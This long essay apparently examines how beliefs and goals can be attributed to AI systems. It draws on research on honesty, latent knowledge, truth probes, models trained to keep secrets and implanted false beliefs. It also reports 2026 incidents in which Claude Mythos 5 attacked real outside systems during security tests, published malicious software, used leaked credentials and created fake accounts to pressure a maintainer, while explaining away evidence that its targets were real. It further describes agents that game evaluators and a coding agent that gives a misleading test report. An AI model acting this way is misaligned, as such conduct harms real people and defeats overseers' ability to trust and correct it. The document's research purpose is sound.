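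When a system describes its own beliefs or aims, checking whether the description is true requires facts about its attitudes. For example, "I wasn't trying to hide the error" is true only if the system wasn't trying to hide it. Such statements are among the ones that matter most for safety. A norm of truthfulness can therefore serve many of the purposes of a norm of honesty, but it can't wholly replace it.

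### Whether outputs mean anything

A system can be truthful without having beliefs, but it has to make statements. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models make any. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that models lack them.

In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means. They argue that a language model can't have such an intention, because it learns only which pieces of text tend to follow which and encodes "bat" the same way for both meanings.

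If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, models can't lie or be honest, and strictly speaking nothing models produce is true or false. They attribute chatbots' usefulness to *ersatz meaning*, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. A norm of truthfulness could still apply to these pretended meanings, but it would need some care, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing whichever reading is likely to teach the reader most. A reader who does this will tend to choose true readings, which would make an ambiguous system look more truthful than it is.

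The claim about models is the weaker part of the argument. A model does start with the same numbers for "bat" in every context, but it then combines them with information from the surrounding words, so the activations differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. Mild realists can also treat the intention behind a word like any other attitude. If a model says that a bat is stuck in the window and then suggests calling a wildlife rescue service, the best interpretation is that it meant the animal. Mild realists can therefore accept that meaning depends on intentions and still hold that many outputs have meaning.

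### What training for honesty could mean

Developers who say they are training a model to be honest may mean different things, depending on what they think a belief is. A full realist means that the model's statements should match definite states inside it. Training could fail to achieve this even if the model behaved perfectly in every situation, so a full realist needs some way to identify those states.

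A fictionalist who calls a model honest can mean that people who treat it as a sincere speaker will form true beliefs. This is a sensible aim, but it is closer to truthfulness than to honesty. On this view, accusing the model of lying is part of the pretence, and only the people who built or used it can really be blamed.

For a mild realist, training a model to be honest means changing its behaviour so that its assertions match the beliefs that best predict everything else it does. No hidden inner state could make such a model dishonest without affecting what it would do. But training might improve behaviour only in the situations the developers test.

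Ren and colleagues raised the MASK scores of two small Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points by adding an instruction to be honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of shifting a model's activations towards honesty. These methods raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent. The gains were largest for facts that the model knew or that the prompt supplied, and smaller for made-up statistics.

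A mild realist would want to know whether the model's unpressured answers stayed the same. If they moved towards what it says under pressure, its score could rise because its opinions had changed, which would be strategic delusion on a small scale. It also matters why a model tells the truth, because one that does so on instruction may also lie on instruction. xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 lied less than Grok 4 because it was better at following instructions. In the same system card, xAI linked this improvement to a new weakness. When the developer's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4.

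## What a model knows but does not say

Suppose a coding agent runs some tests, sees that half of them never started, and reports that no test failed. The report is true, but it leaves out what the user most needed to know. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model has and can use but does not report. It worries safety researchers because a capable model may notice things that people can't check or don't think to ask about. It also seems to be a problem for mild realism, because if a belief is a pattern in behaviour, it's hard to see how a model could have one that it doesn't reveal.

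### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond. Its *predictor* uses images from a security camera to forecast what the camera would show after a given sequence of actions, such as closing a door. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and picks one whose forecast looks good to people.

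Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast would show the diamond in its place, so people would approve the plan. Yet the predictor seems to know about the photograph, because it could hardly forecast the camera's view correctly without taking the photograph into account.

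Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's inner calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on scenes they fully understand, for example ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would get every answer right in training:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's account of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and answers accordingly.
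- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

With the photograph in front of the lens, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They suppose that an agent has its own model of the world, A, which gives every possible answer a probability in the light of what the agent observes. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

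Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every other possible answer y′.

In other words, an honest agent gives its best guess. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the best guess of whoever marks its answers.

Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, two results about agents that do as well as possible in every situation. One is that every such agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer who labels computer code as correct or faulty always misses one kind of bug, which occurs in 3 per cent of the training examples. An honest agent gets the reward 97 per cent of the time, while an agent that has learned that the engineer misses this bug gets it every time.

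The other result applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The honest agent and the simulator then get the same reward, so a training method that doesn't favor one of two equally capable agents may produce either, even with more examples of the same kind.

The proofs assume that the agent and its developers divide up the world in the same way, so every question is about something the agent assigns probabilities to. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model matched the question. A mild realist would expect indeterminacy in such a case more than in a question about a diamond.

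### What separates the two reporters

The translator and the simulator answer differently whenever a trick fools people, so they differ in behaviour, as mild realism requires. The impossibility result covers only the answers that evaluators can reward, and a reporter would give other answers too. There is therefore a fact about which reporter the developers have trained, even if no one can tell from the training record.

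But the answer "yes" is dishonest only if the system believes that the diamond is gone. The predictor only forecasts pictures, and its forecast shows a diamond. To find out what it believes, someone could change the actions and ask what the camera would show if, for example, a guard brushed the lens with his sleeve, or carried the pedestal into the next room and filmed it there. If the new forecasts show a photograph falling to the floor and an empty pedestal, the best interpretation is that the predictor believes the diamond is gone, because that belief predicts all the forecasts, including the original one that shows the diamond.

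On this answer, a model's latent knowledge consists in what it would do in other circumstances. But somebody has to think of a circumstance that would reveal the knowledge, and the search procedure may have found a form of tampering that no check people can devise would detect. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even then, so installing more cameras would not satisfy them.

In an extreme case, the predictor would forecast the same pictures for a fake diamond and a real one, whatever sequence of actions was taken. A mild realist would then have to say that there is no fact about which of them the predictor believes is on the pedestal. This would be strange, because the predictor would have to forecast the same footage even if a jeweller were filmed examining the stone.

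Another answer is to look for the fact in the model's activations. The predictor should compute differently when it forecasts a photograph of a diamond than when it forecasts a real diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes research on using this difference to tell whether the predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault or only to appear to be there. This evidence could be available before anyone has thought of a test that would reveal what the predictor expects.

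For a full realist, the right pattern in the activations could be the belief itself. A mild realist can use it as evidence about what the model would do in untested circumstances, as with the brain scan in Ella's case. If a model's activations contain information about the theft but nothing the model would ever do depends on it, a full realist could still say that the model knows about the theft, but a mild realist would deny it.

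### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads from a model's activations whether a sentence is true or false. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect sentences whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They feed each sentence to the model and record its activations at one stage of the calculation, usually at the last word. This gives a list of several thousand numbers.
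3. A standard procedure finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones.
4. They test the probe on sentences it has not met before.

The probe receives only the activations, so if it does well, they must contain something that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this correlation is not enough for belief. They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

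| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | It does no better than chance on capital cities |
| Coherence | Its readings fit together logically and survive rephrasing | It accepts "A is left of B" and rejects "B is right of A" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for every subject | It works for numbers but not for cities |
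| Use | The model relies on the representation in producing its output | Changing the representation makes no difference to what the model does |

The accuracy condition resembles Dennett's rule that an interpreter should start by attributing true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but found truth much easier to check. Researchers can still check truth only where they already know the answer, so they cannot test the condition on a photograph that has fooled everyone.

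Researchers can test a probe for coherence even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even or an odd number of stars. The probe should not give each possibility a probability of 90 per cent. However, a probe could also pass by tracking something other than truth, since many other things are coherent enough, such as what most Westerners believe.

### Two probes that agree in training

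Suppose a model's activations contain two signals for every sentence. One of them, t, is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The other, h, is +1 if most people would call the sentence true and −1 if they would call it false. A probe with weights a and b calculates

score = a·t + b·h

and classifies a sentence as true if the score is positive. If the training set contains only sentences that most people judge correctly, h always equals t, and the score is (a + b)t. Any probe for which a + b is positive is then perfect. When most people are wrong about a sentence, h equals −t, and the score is (a − b)t.

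| What the probe reads | a | b | Correct in training | Correct where most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Popular opinion only | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 100% | No verdict, since the score is 0 |

As with the translator and the simulator, and with Brown and Jones, two schemes fit the whole record but differ on the cases that matter. Adding common misconceptions to the training set would separate these two probes, but Herrmann and Levinstein list other properties a probe could be tracking, such as being true and easy to verify online. Each property needs its own test sentences, and for some properties nobody could label the sentences.

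Researchers can also find out which signal the model uses. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) stress that reading information from activations shows only that the information is there. In one study they describe, researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it must have relied on that information.

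Suppose that changing t alters which drug a model recommends, while changing h alters only its forecasts of what patients will say. Then t represents the model's own beliefs, and h represents what it thinks other people believe. If h also determined the recommendations, the model would believe whatever is popular, and a probe that read h would be reading its beliefs correctly. In both cases, the use condition identifies the model's beliefs by what the model would do, and mild realism holds that this is what facts about its beliefs consist in.

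Early work on truth probes shows that a probe can easily score well while tracking something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did very well on their own data, which contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherence instead of using labels, was also fragile.

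Later work has repaired much of this. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear signal for truth in sufficiently large models. The signal carried over from one set of sentences to another, and changing it could make a model treat a false statement as true. Bürger and colleagues found two signals, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated.

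Their result may explain part of the earlier failure. Suppose the second signal equals t in affirmative sentences and −t in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences may then weight both signals equally, and the two cancel out in negated sentences. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence on use unclear, and that there is no consensus that models have beliefs.

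### Models trained to keep a secret

It's easier to test these methods on a model if researchers have planted the knowledge themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One follows an instruction that appears in the prompt in Base64, a way of encoding text, but never reveals what the instruction is.
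- One gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

For the last kind, they used 500 questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited one gender but never stated the gender. They added examples of denial and ten times as much unrelated conversation, so that the training would not leave unnaturally strong traces in the activations. The trained model then answered new questions that depended on the user's gender about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the user's gender.

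The belief that the user is a woman also predicts what the model does in quite different tests, which counts against the objection that it has only learned a habit of giving women's answers. In one method, Cywiński and colleagues asked the model for its secret, began its reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. In another, they had it write the user's side of the conversation, where the training in secrecy might not apply. They gave the results to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret, and these two methods worked best.

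Methods that look inside the model helped too, though less. One of them, the *logit lens*, shows which words the activations partway through the calculation would produce if the calculation ended there. In examples that Cywiński and colleagues chose for clarity, it revealed strong signs of "female" while the model denied knowing the user's gender.

The advice, the completed sentences and the activations are all evidence of the same fact, which is the kind of triangulation Ladyman recommends. They also show how a belief can be a pattern in a model's behaviour and still be secret, because the model's denials are only a small part of what it does and the belief predicts the rest of its behaviour.

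*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* covers only a few secret words, while *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a test on 20. The best method in that test was a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but an AI agent with retrieval tools and no special training came close. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, did much worse than both. The agent was noticeably better than the trained model at finding the user's gender.

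*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports on models trained to suppress sensitive topics by their developers, rather than by researchers who study secrets. One Qwen model's answers included 26 per cent of the facts on a list, and 73 per cent after further training in honesty. The facts must have come from the model, because the honesty training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, and data written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than data from Western ones.

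This experiment also shows that only some of what a model would do in other circumstances counts toward what it knows. Almost any model would state a fact after being trained on it, even if it didn't know it beforehand. The change in circumstances must not supply the information. Training the model to be honest meets this condition, as does starting its reply with "My secret is:", but mentioning the answer in the prompt does not.

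Looking inside a model can add little when questioning already predicts its decisions well. *Pando* (2026) describes models that make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. Some explain their decisions faithfully, some unfaithfully and some not at all. The paper proves a limit on how much an internal method can improve predictions of a model's decisions once the predictor has the model's answers and explanations. For example, someone who can predict 95 per cent of the decisions from questioning alone can gain at most five percentage points from the activations. Internal methods therefore have most to offer when a model gives no explanation or a false one.

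### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Researchers can also implant a falsehood and test whether the model comes to believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

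They compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. The first was to write 20 persuasive prompts and use the best one. The second was to edit the model's stored numbers directly. The third, called *synthetic document finetuning*, was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the usual 350. If a model really believes this, it should use 450 when it writes code for a smart oven and account for the higher temperature when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. It should also keep the belief when challenged. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

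Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents usually used the facts and kept to them when challenged, except when the facts were the most absurd. Making these models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly changed their answers.

Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes. A standard probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false. It did this for both document-trained and prompted models, so it did not detect the shallowness that a few challenges had exposed.

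They also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier recent events.

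For many facts, the standard probe indicates belief, but the stricter one finds a difference between them and ordinary truths. Slocum and colleagues warn that this difference needn't mean disbelief. Their invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the stricter probe may have picked up on that. For a mild realist, the difference matters only if it sometimes affects what the model does.

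One model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly said the law was false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Both responses are predictable, and there is a fact about what the model will do in each kind of task, but there may be no fact about whether it simply believes the law.

Training a new model for every falsehood is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, and stated the fact each document assumed before the document itself. When they say a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does.

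The model was tested on new facts, and an answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent, a gain of about ten points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts.

The measure is strict about whether a model cites the source of a fact, which has little to do with whether it believes the fact. The original model nearly always cited the source when it relied on a false fact, but a patient who says "my doctor tells me I have high blood pressure" normally believes it. Still, a model that keeps citing its prompt may just be following instructions. The newly trained model also gave up its facts more readily when users pushed back than models trained on a single fact did.

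Sutradhar and Roger looked for evidence inside the models with a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens, which measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle of the calculation. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly at all in the newly trained model. This is some evidence that the newly trained model believed the false fact, although a model might register that something is false without any of these words appearing.

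Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for relying on a fact without naming the prompt as its source. Its scores rose, and on some tests it nearly matched the models trained on one fact. But the researchers trusted these scores less, because the training now closely resembled the test.

Mild realism can explain this distrust. It treats belief as a pattern in behaviour, and although the training changed the model's behaviour, the reward covered only a narrow range of questions. A model can learn to pass those without changing how it debugs code, estimates quantities or responds to doubt. A measure therefore becomes weaker evidence about the rest of the pattern as training targets it more closely.

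### Behaviour first or activations first

Chalmers wants researchers to find out systematically which attitudes a system has. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* gives the example of a model that is representing a certain group of people and the refusal of loans. Researchers also need to know whether the model believes that lenders often turn the group down or wants them to.

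Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move will win, with probability 0.8, and then the goal of making that move. Since a system may have endlessly many attitudes, he expects logs to be partial, covering only the currently active ones, for example.

Chalmers builds on David Lewis, who imagined working out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. For an AI system, these facts would include its weights, activations and behaviour. Two principles connect such facts to beliefs and desires. Under the *information principle*, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the *use principle*, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. The Decoder reports that Chalmers thinks probes rely mostly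 on the information principle, and that no current method comes close to a full log of a system's beliefs and desires.

Friedman and Duede think researchers should begin with behaviour in many different contexts, and they draw an analogy with the study of electric fish. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

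Their main argument concerns the difference between believing and *accepting*. A surgeon may accept that a patient is allergic to latex, and wear other gloves, without believing it. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief is supposed to change only with the evidence. Both are fairly coherent and influence what someone does in many areas of life, so a representation of something merely accepted could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what the model does.

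Slocum and colleagues' results support Friedman and Duede here. Challenging the models distinguished the prompted ones from the deeply trained ones, which the standard probe failed to do. There is also more behaviour to study than in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein turned to activations partly because models did little besides produce text and could not be paid for winning bets. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training, prompts, tools and available conversation length.

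Putting behaviour first doesn't solve the vault problem, however, because people can't stage a situation they can't imagine. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, but deny that they are the largest part of the work. It is sensible to first use varied behaviour to establish what a signal in the activations means, then use that signal as a warning in situations nobody has tested.

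In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that models reason and have beliefs, but argue that finding a suitable inner state is neither necessary nor sufficient for either.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. The module rarely takes part in speech, and the speaker normally puts sentences together by quick shortcuts. In spare moments, the module checks some of the sentences and corrects the shortcuts. A scan of the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts, yet Cappelen and Dever think the speaker is following the rules, so following a rule doesn't require using it to produce each sentence. The module could even be outside the head, for example in a linguist who corrects the speaker.

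To show that it isn't sufficient, Cappelen and Dever discuss a method for finding the image that most strongly activates part of a network. Researchers may see a dog's snout in the image and conclude that the network recognises dogs by their snouts, but they supplied the description "snout" themselves. In another example, the neurons that are active whenever you think about Aristotle form the shape of Argentina, but nobody would conclude from this that you were thinking about Argentina.

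This is a good objection to naming a state by what it resembles or correlates with. It has less force if researchers change the state and the network then misjudges only animals with unusual snouts, because the name then rests on what the state does. Cappelen and Dever allow that such data, together with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about content. Their other argument implies that, in the vault case, a probe that finds no sign of tampering is weak evidence that the predictor doesn't know of any.

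### Does a real pattern need its own circuit?

A *circuit* is a part of a network that causes a particular behaviour. If a model's behaviour fits a belief or a rule, some researchers will want to find its circuit before they call the pattern real. Linguists and philosophers have been debating a similar question about grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to commentaries on an earlier article about what language models can teach linguists. They hold that linguists have discovered many of the real patterns of language, and that these patterns help explain both brains and models. They would not deny that a model has linguistic structure just because its inner representations differ from what a particular theory of grammar suggests. To find out which representations are real, a question they connect with commentaries by Millière and by Nefdt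 and Ladyman, they recommend studying the network's mechanisms.

Researchers look inside a model because its behaviour may come from a simpler rule than the one it seems to follow. In "the keys are here", a model could choose "are" because "keys" is the subject or because "keys" is the nearest noun. "The keys to the cabinet are here" separates the two rules, since the nearest noun is now "cabinet", which would take "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models handle such sentences well, and that researchers have found circuits that match verbs to their subjects.

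A mild realist doesn't need to find a circuit to say that a model follows a rule, since Dennett allowed that believers could work differently inside. One model might match verbs to subjects with a compact circuit, and another by spreading the work over many parts that also do other things. If they do it equally well, both follow the rule. A circuit is most useful for showing where the pattern will fail, for example if it can keep track of a subject for only 20 words.

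In a case from grammar, too, the training method determined which of two rules a network learned. Futrell and Mahowald describe networks that had learned to turn statements into questions using a rule based on word order instead of sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training examples with a different training objective, and the networks learned the structural rule. The proof that training may produce an evaluation simulator requires training to be indifferent between rules that fit the same examples, and this case shows that it isn't always. Some training method might likewise produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. To check that it did, developers would need cases in which they know the truth and the person being simulated would get it wrong.

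## Which goals a system has

Researchers can test a truth probe on sentences they already know to be true or false. They have no comparable set of known goals for an AI system, and they can infer its goals from its actions only if they know what it believes. A driver who slows down outside a school may want to protect children she thinks are about to cross, or she may care only about her licence and think there is a speed camera. Both combinations of belief and desire predict that she will brake.

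A little arithmetic shows how general the problem is. Suppose an agent can finish a task by a method that will harm certain people if they are real and not part of a simulation. Let *b* be how much it wants to finish, *h* how much it wants to avoid the harm, and *q* the probability it gives to the people being real. If it weighs these up in the standard way, it goes ahead whenever

b > q × h.

If *b* is 1, an agent goes ahead when *q* × *h* is less than 1. A careful agent, with *h* at 10, goes ahead if it is 95 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, because *q* × *h* is then 0.5. A callous agent, with *h* at 0.5, goes ahead even if it is 95 per cent sure that the people are real, because *q* × *h* is then 0.475. An observer who sees an agent go ahead can therefore infer that the product is less than 1, but can't infer the value of either factor.

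An observer has to change one factor and hold the other fixed to tell the two agents apart. If both agents become 95 per cent sure that the people are real, q × h rises to 9.5 for the careful agent, which then stops. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of test for suspected deception.

A system's beliefs are easier to identify than its goals, because the world limits what is true and nothing similar limits what a system that never evolved might want. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating the goals in the prompt. Stating facts in the prompt and inferring the goals is riskier, because the model may not believe those facts.

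### The security tests of 2026

In 2026, several AI models broke into real outside systems while researchers were testing their hacking skills. The companies had to decide whether those models were more like the careful agent or the callous one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

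In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a firm's live database.

The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this description and reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. On this reading, *q* was low, and *h* could have been as high as anyone would want. By September, Anthropic regretted saying so much about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now thought that Mythos 5 had explained away the evidence that the targets were real and pursued its task recklessly.

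Part of the case for this change is that the model could recognise signs of real systems. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72 per cent and ignored the question in the rest. The copies' judgements don't show that the model recognised the signs at the time. It may have missed them because it had already settled on the simulation explanation.

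The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to the plan, it admitted that they might in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answer (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent).

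Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. Anthropic calls this negligent, and the arithmetic above shows why it is also evidence about the model's goals. An agent that goes ahead without checking can expect b − q × h. One that checks first, and goes ahead only in a simulation, can expect (1 − q) × b. The check is therefore worth

q × (h − b).

To the careful agent, a check is then worth 0.45, nearly half the value of finishing the task. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 at one point for the probability that its target was real, it said 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when they asked why it was still going ahead. Even at 1 per cent, a check is worth 0.09 to an agent with *h* at 10. There was plenty of time for one, since the runs lasted at least ten hours. To the callous agent, a check is worth nothing. Mythos 5 did not check, which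 counts against the careful reading, but not decisively, since a careful agent that was practically certain the target was not real would also see no point in checking.

Two other Claude models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An internal research model decided at first that it had reached a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In most replays of that transcript, however, it carried on attacking. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is careful or callous.

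### Telling the model that the target is real

Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. When the transcript included signs that the system was real, the model said in about 88 per cent of runs that it might be real, compared with 11 per cent without them. It still acted outside its permitted area in about 45 per cent of runs, as before.

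The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, investigated a separate incident from its own tests in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's early view that it could not be certain how much the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

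*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tried to find out. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and inserted up to 16 direct or indirect statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program making up the responses so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

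With about four additions, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it attacked in every observed run. When a section telling it not to attack was then added to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

| Possible reading of Mythos 5 | Given evidence that the target is real | Also told not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| It would not harm people it thought were real | Stops | Stops |
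| It wants to finish the task and gives strangers little weight, but usually obeys explicit limits | Attacks | Usually stops |
| It wants to do harm, or to finish whatever anyone says | Attacks | Attacks |
| **What it did** | **Attacked in every run** | **Stopped in 22 of 25** |

The middle reading fits the evidence best. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task when it analyzed its own incidents. These results are strong evidence against the simple account that Mythos 5 lacked only the facts, and against the idea that it had a goal of hurting anyone.

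One of Anthropic's replays complicates this. The researchers added an unambiguous statement to the latest output that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that statement added, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so, as a careful agent might.

Where the information was placed may explain the difference. AISI's additions were in a summary that the model then worked from for many turns, while Anthropic's line came immediately before the next action. Anthropic found a similar effect when it reminded the model which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A goal whose effect weakens this much within three turns is hard to describe with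 a single fixed value of *h*.

### What the replays leave open

Even if Mythos 5 says when asked that the maintainer is real, it may not be using that information while it works. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same tests on other models and checked the runs where a model attacked for any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. They found it in only 11 to 57 per cent of those runs, depending on the model.

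In the other runs, the term *q* × *h* seems to play no part in the decision. That would happen if either *q* or *h* were zero, so the mistaken agent and the callous one may fit these runs equally well. A mild realist can accept that there may be no fact about which of the two is zero. It is still a fact about the wider pattern that information about harm changes what the model says much more than what it does.

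The arithmetic also assumes that beliefs depend on evidence and not on desires. Mythos 5 may violate that assumption. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such assistants. If these mistakes were just carelessness, some of them should have favoured the conclusion that he was real.

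This looks like *motivated reasoning*, in which a wish to reach some conclusion distorts how someone weighs the evidence. It makes *q* depend on *b*, so the more the agent wants to finish, the less likely it thinks it is that anyone will get hurt. New evidence may then fail to raise *q*, in which case the usual way of telling the careful agent from the callous one no longer works. Interpreters can still make sense of people who reason this way. A father who explains away every sign that his son steals may sincerely believe the boy is innocent, and we can predict what he will say and which evidence he will avoid. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Measurements of its activations gave only weak evidence that it was less sure of the simulation than it said.

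Another difficulty with replays is that they really are simulations. Anthropic built a test version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. An agent that was careful to avoid real harm could also act this way once it had noticed the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise testers to count harmful behaviour in such cases as important evidence, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are not being tested.

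### A score for goals

The replays compare a few proposed readings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a general score. It starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour, and measures how much the attribution helps.

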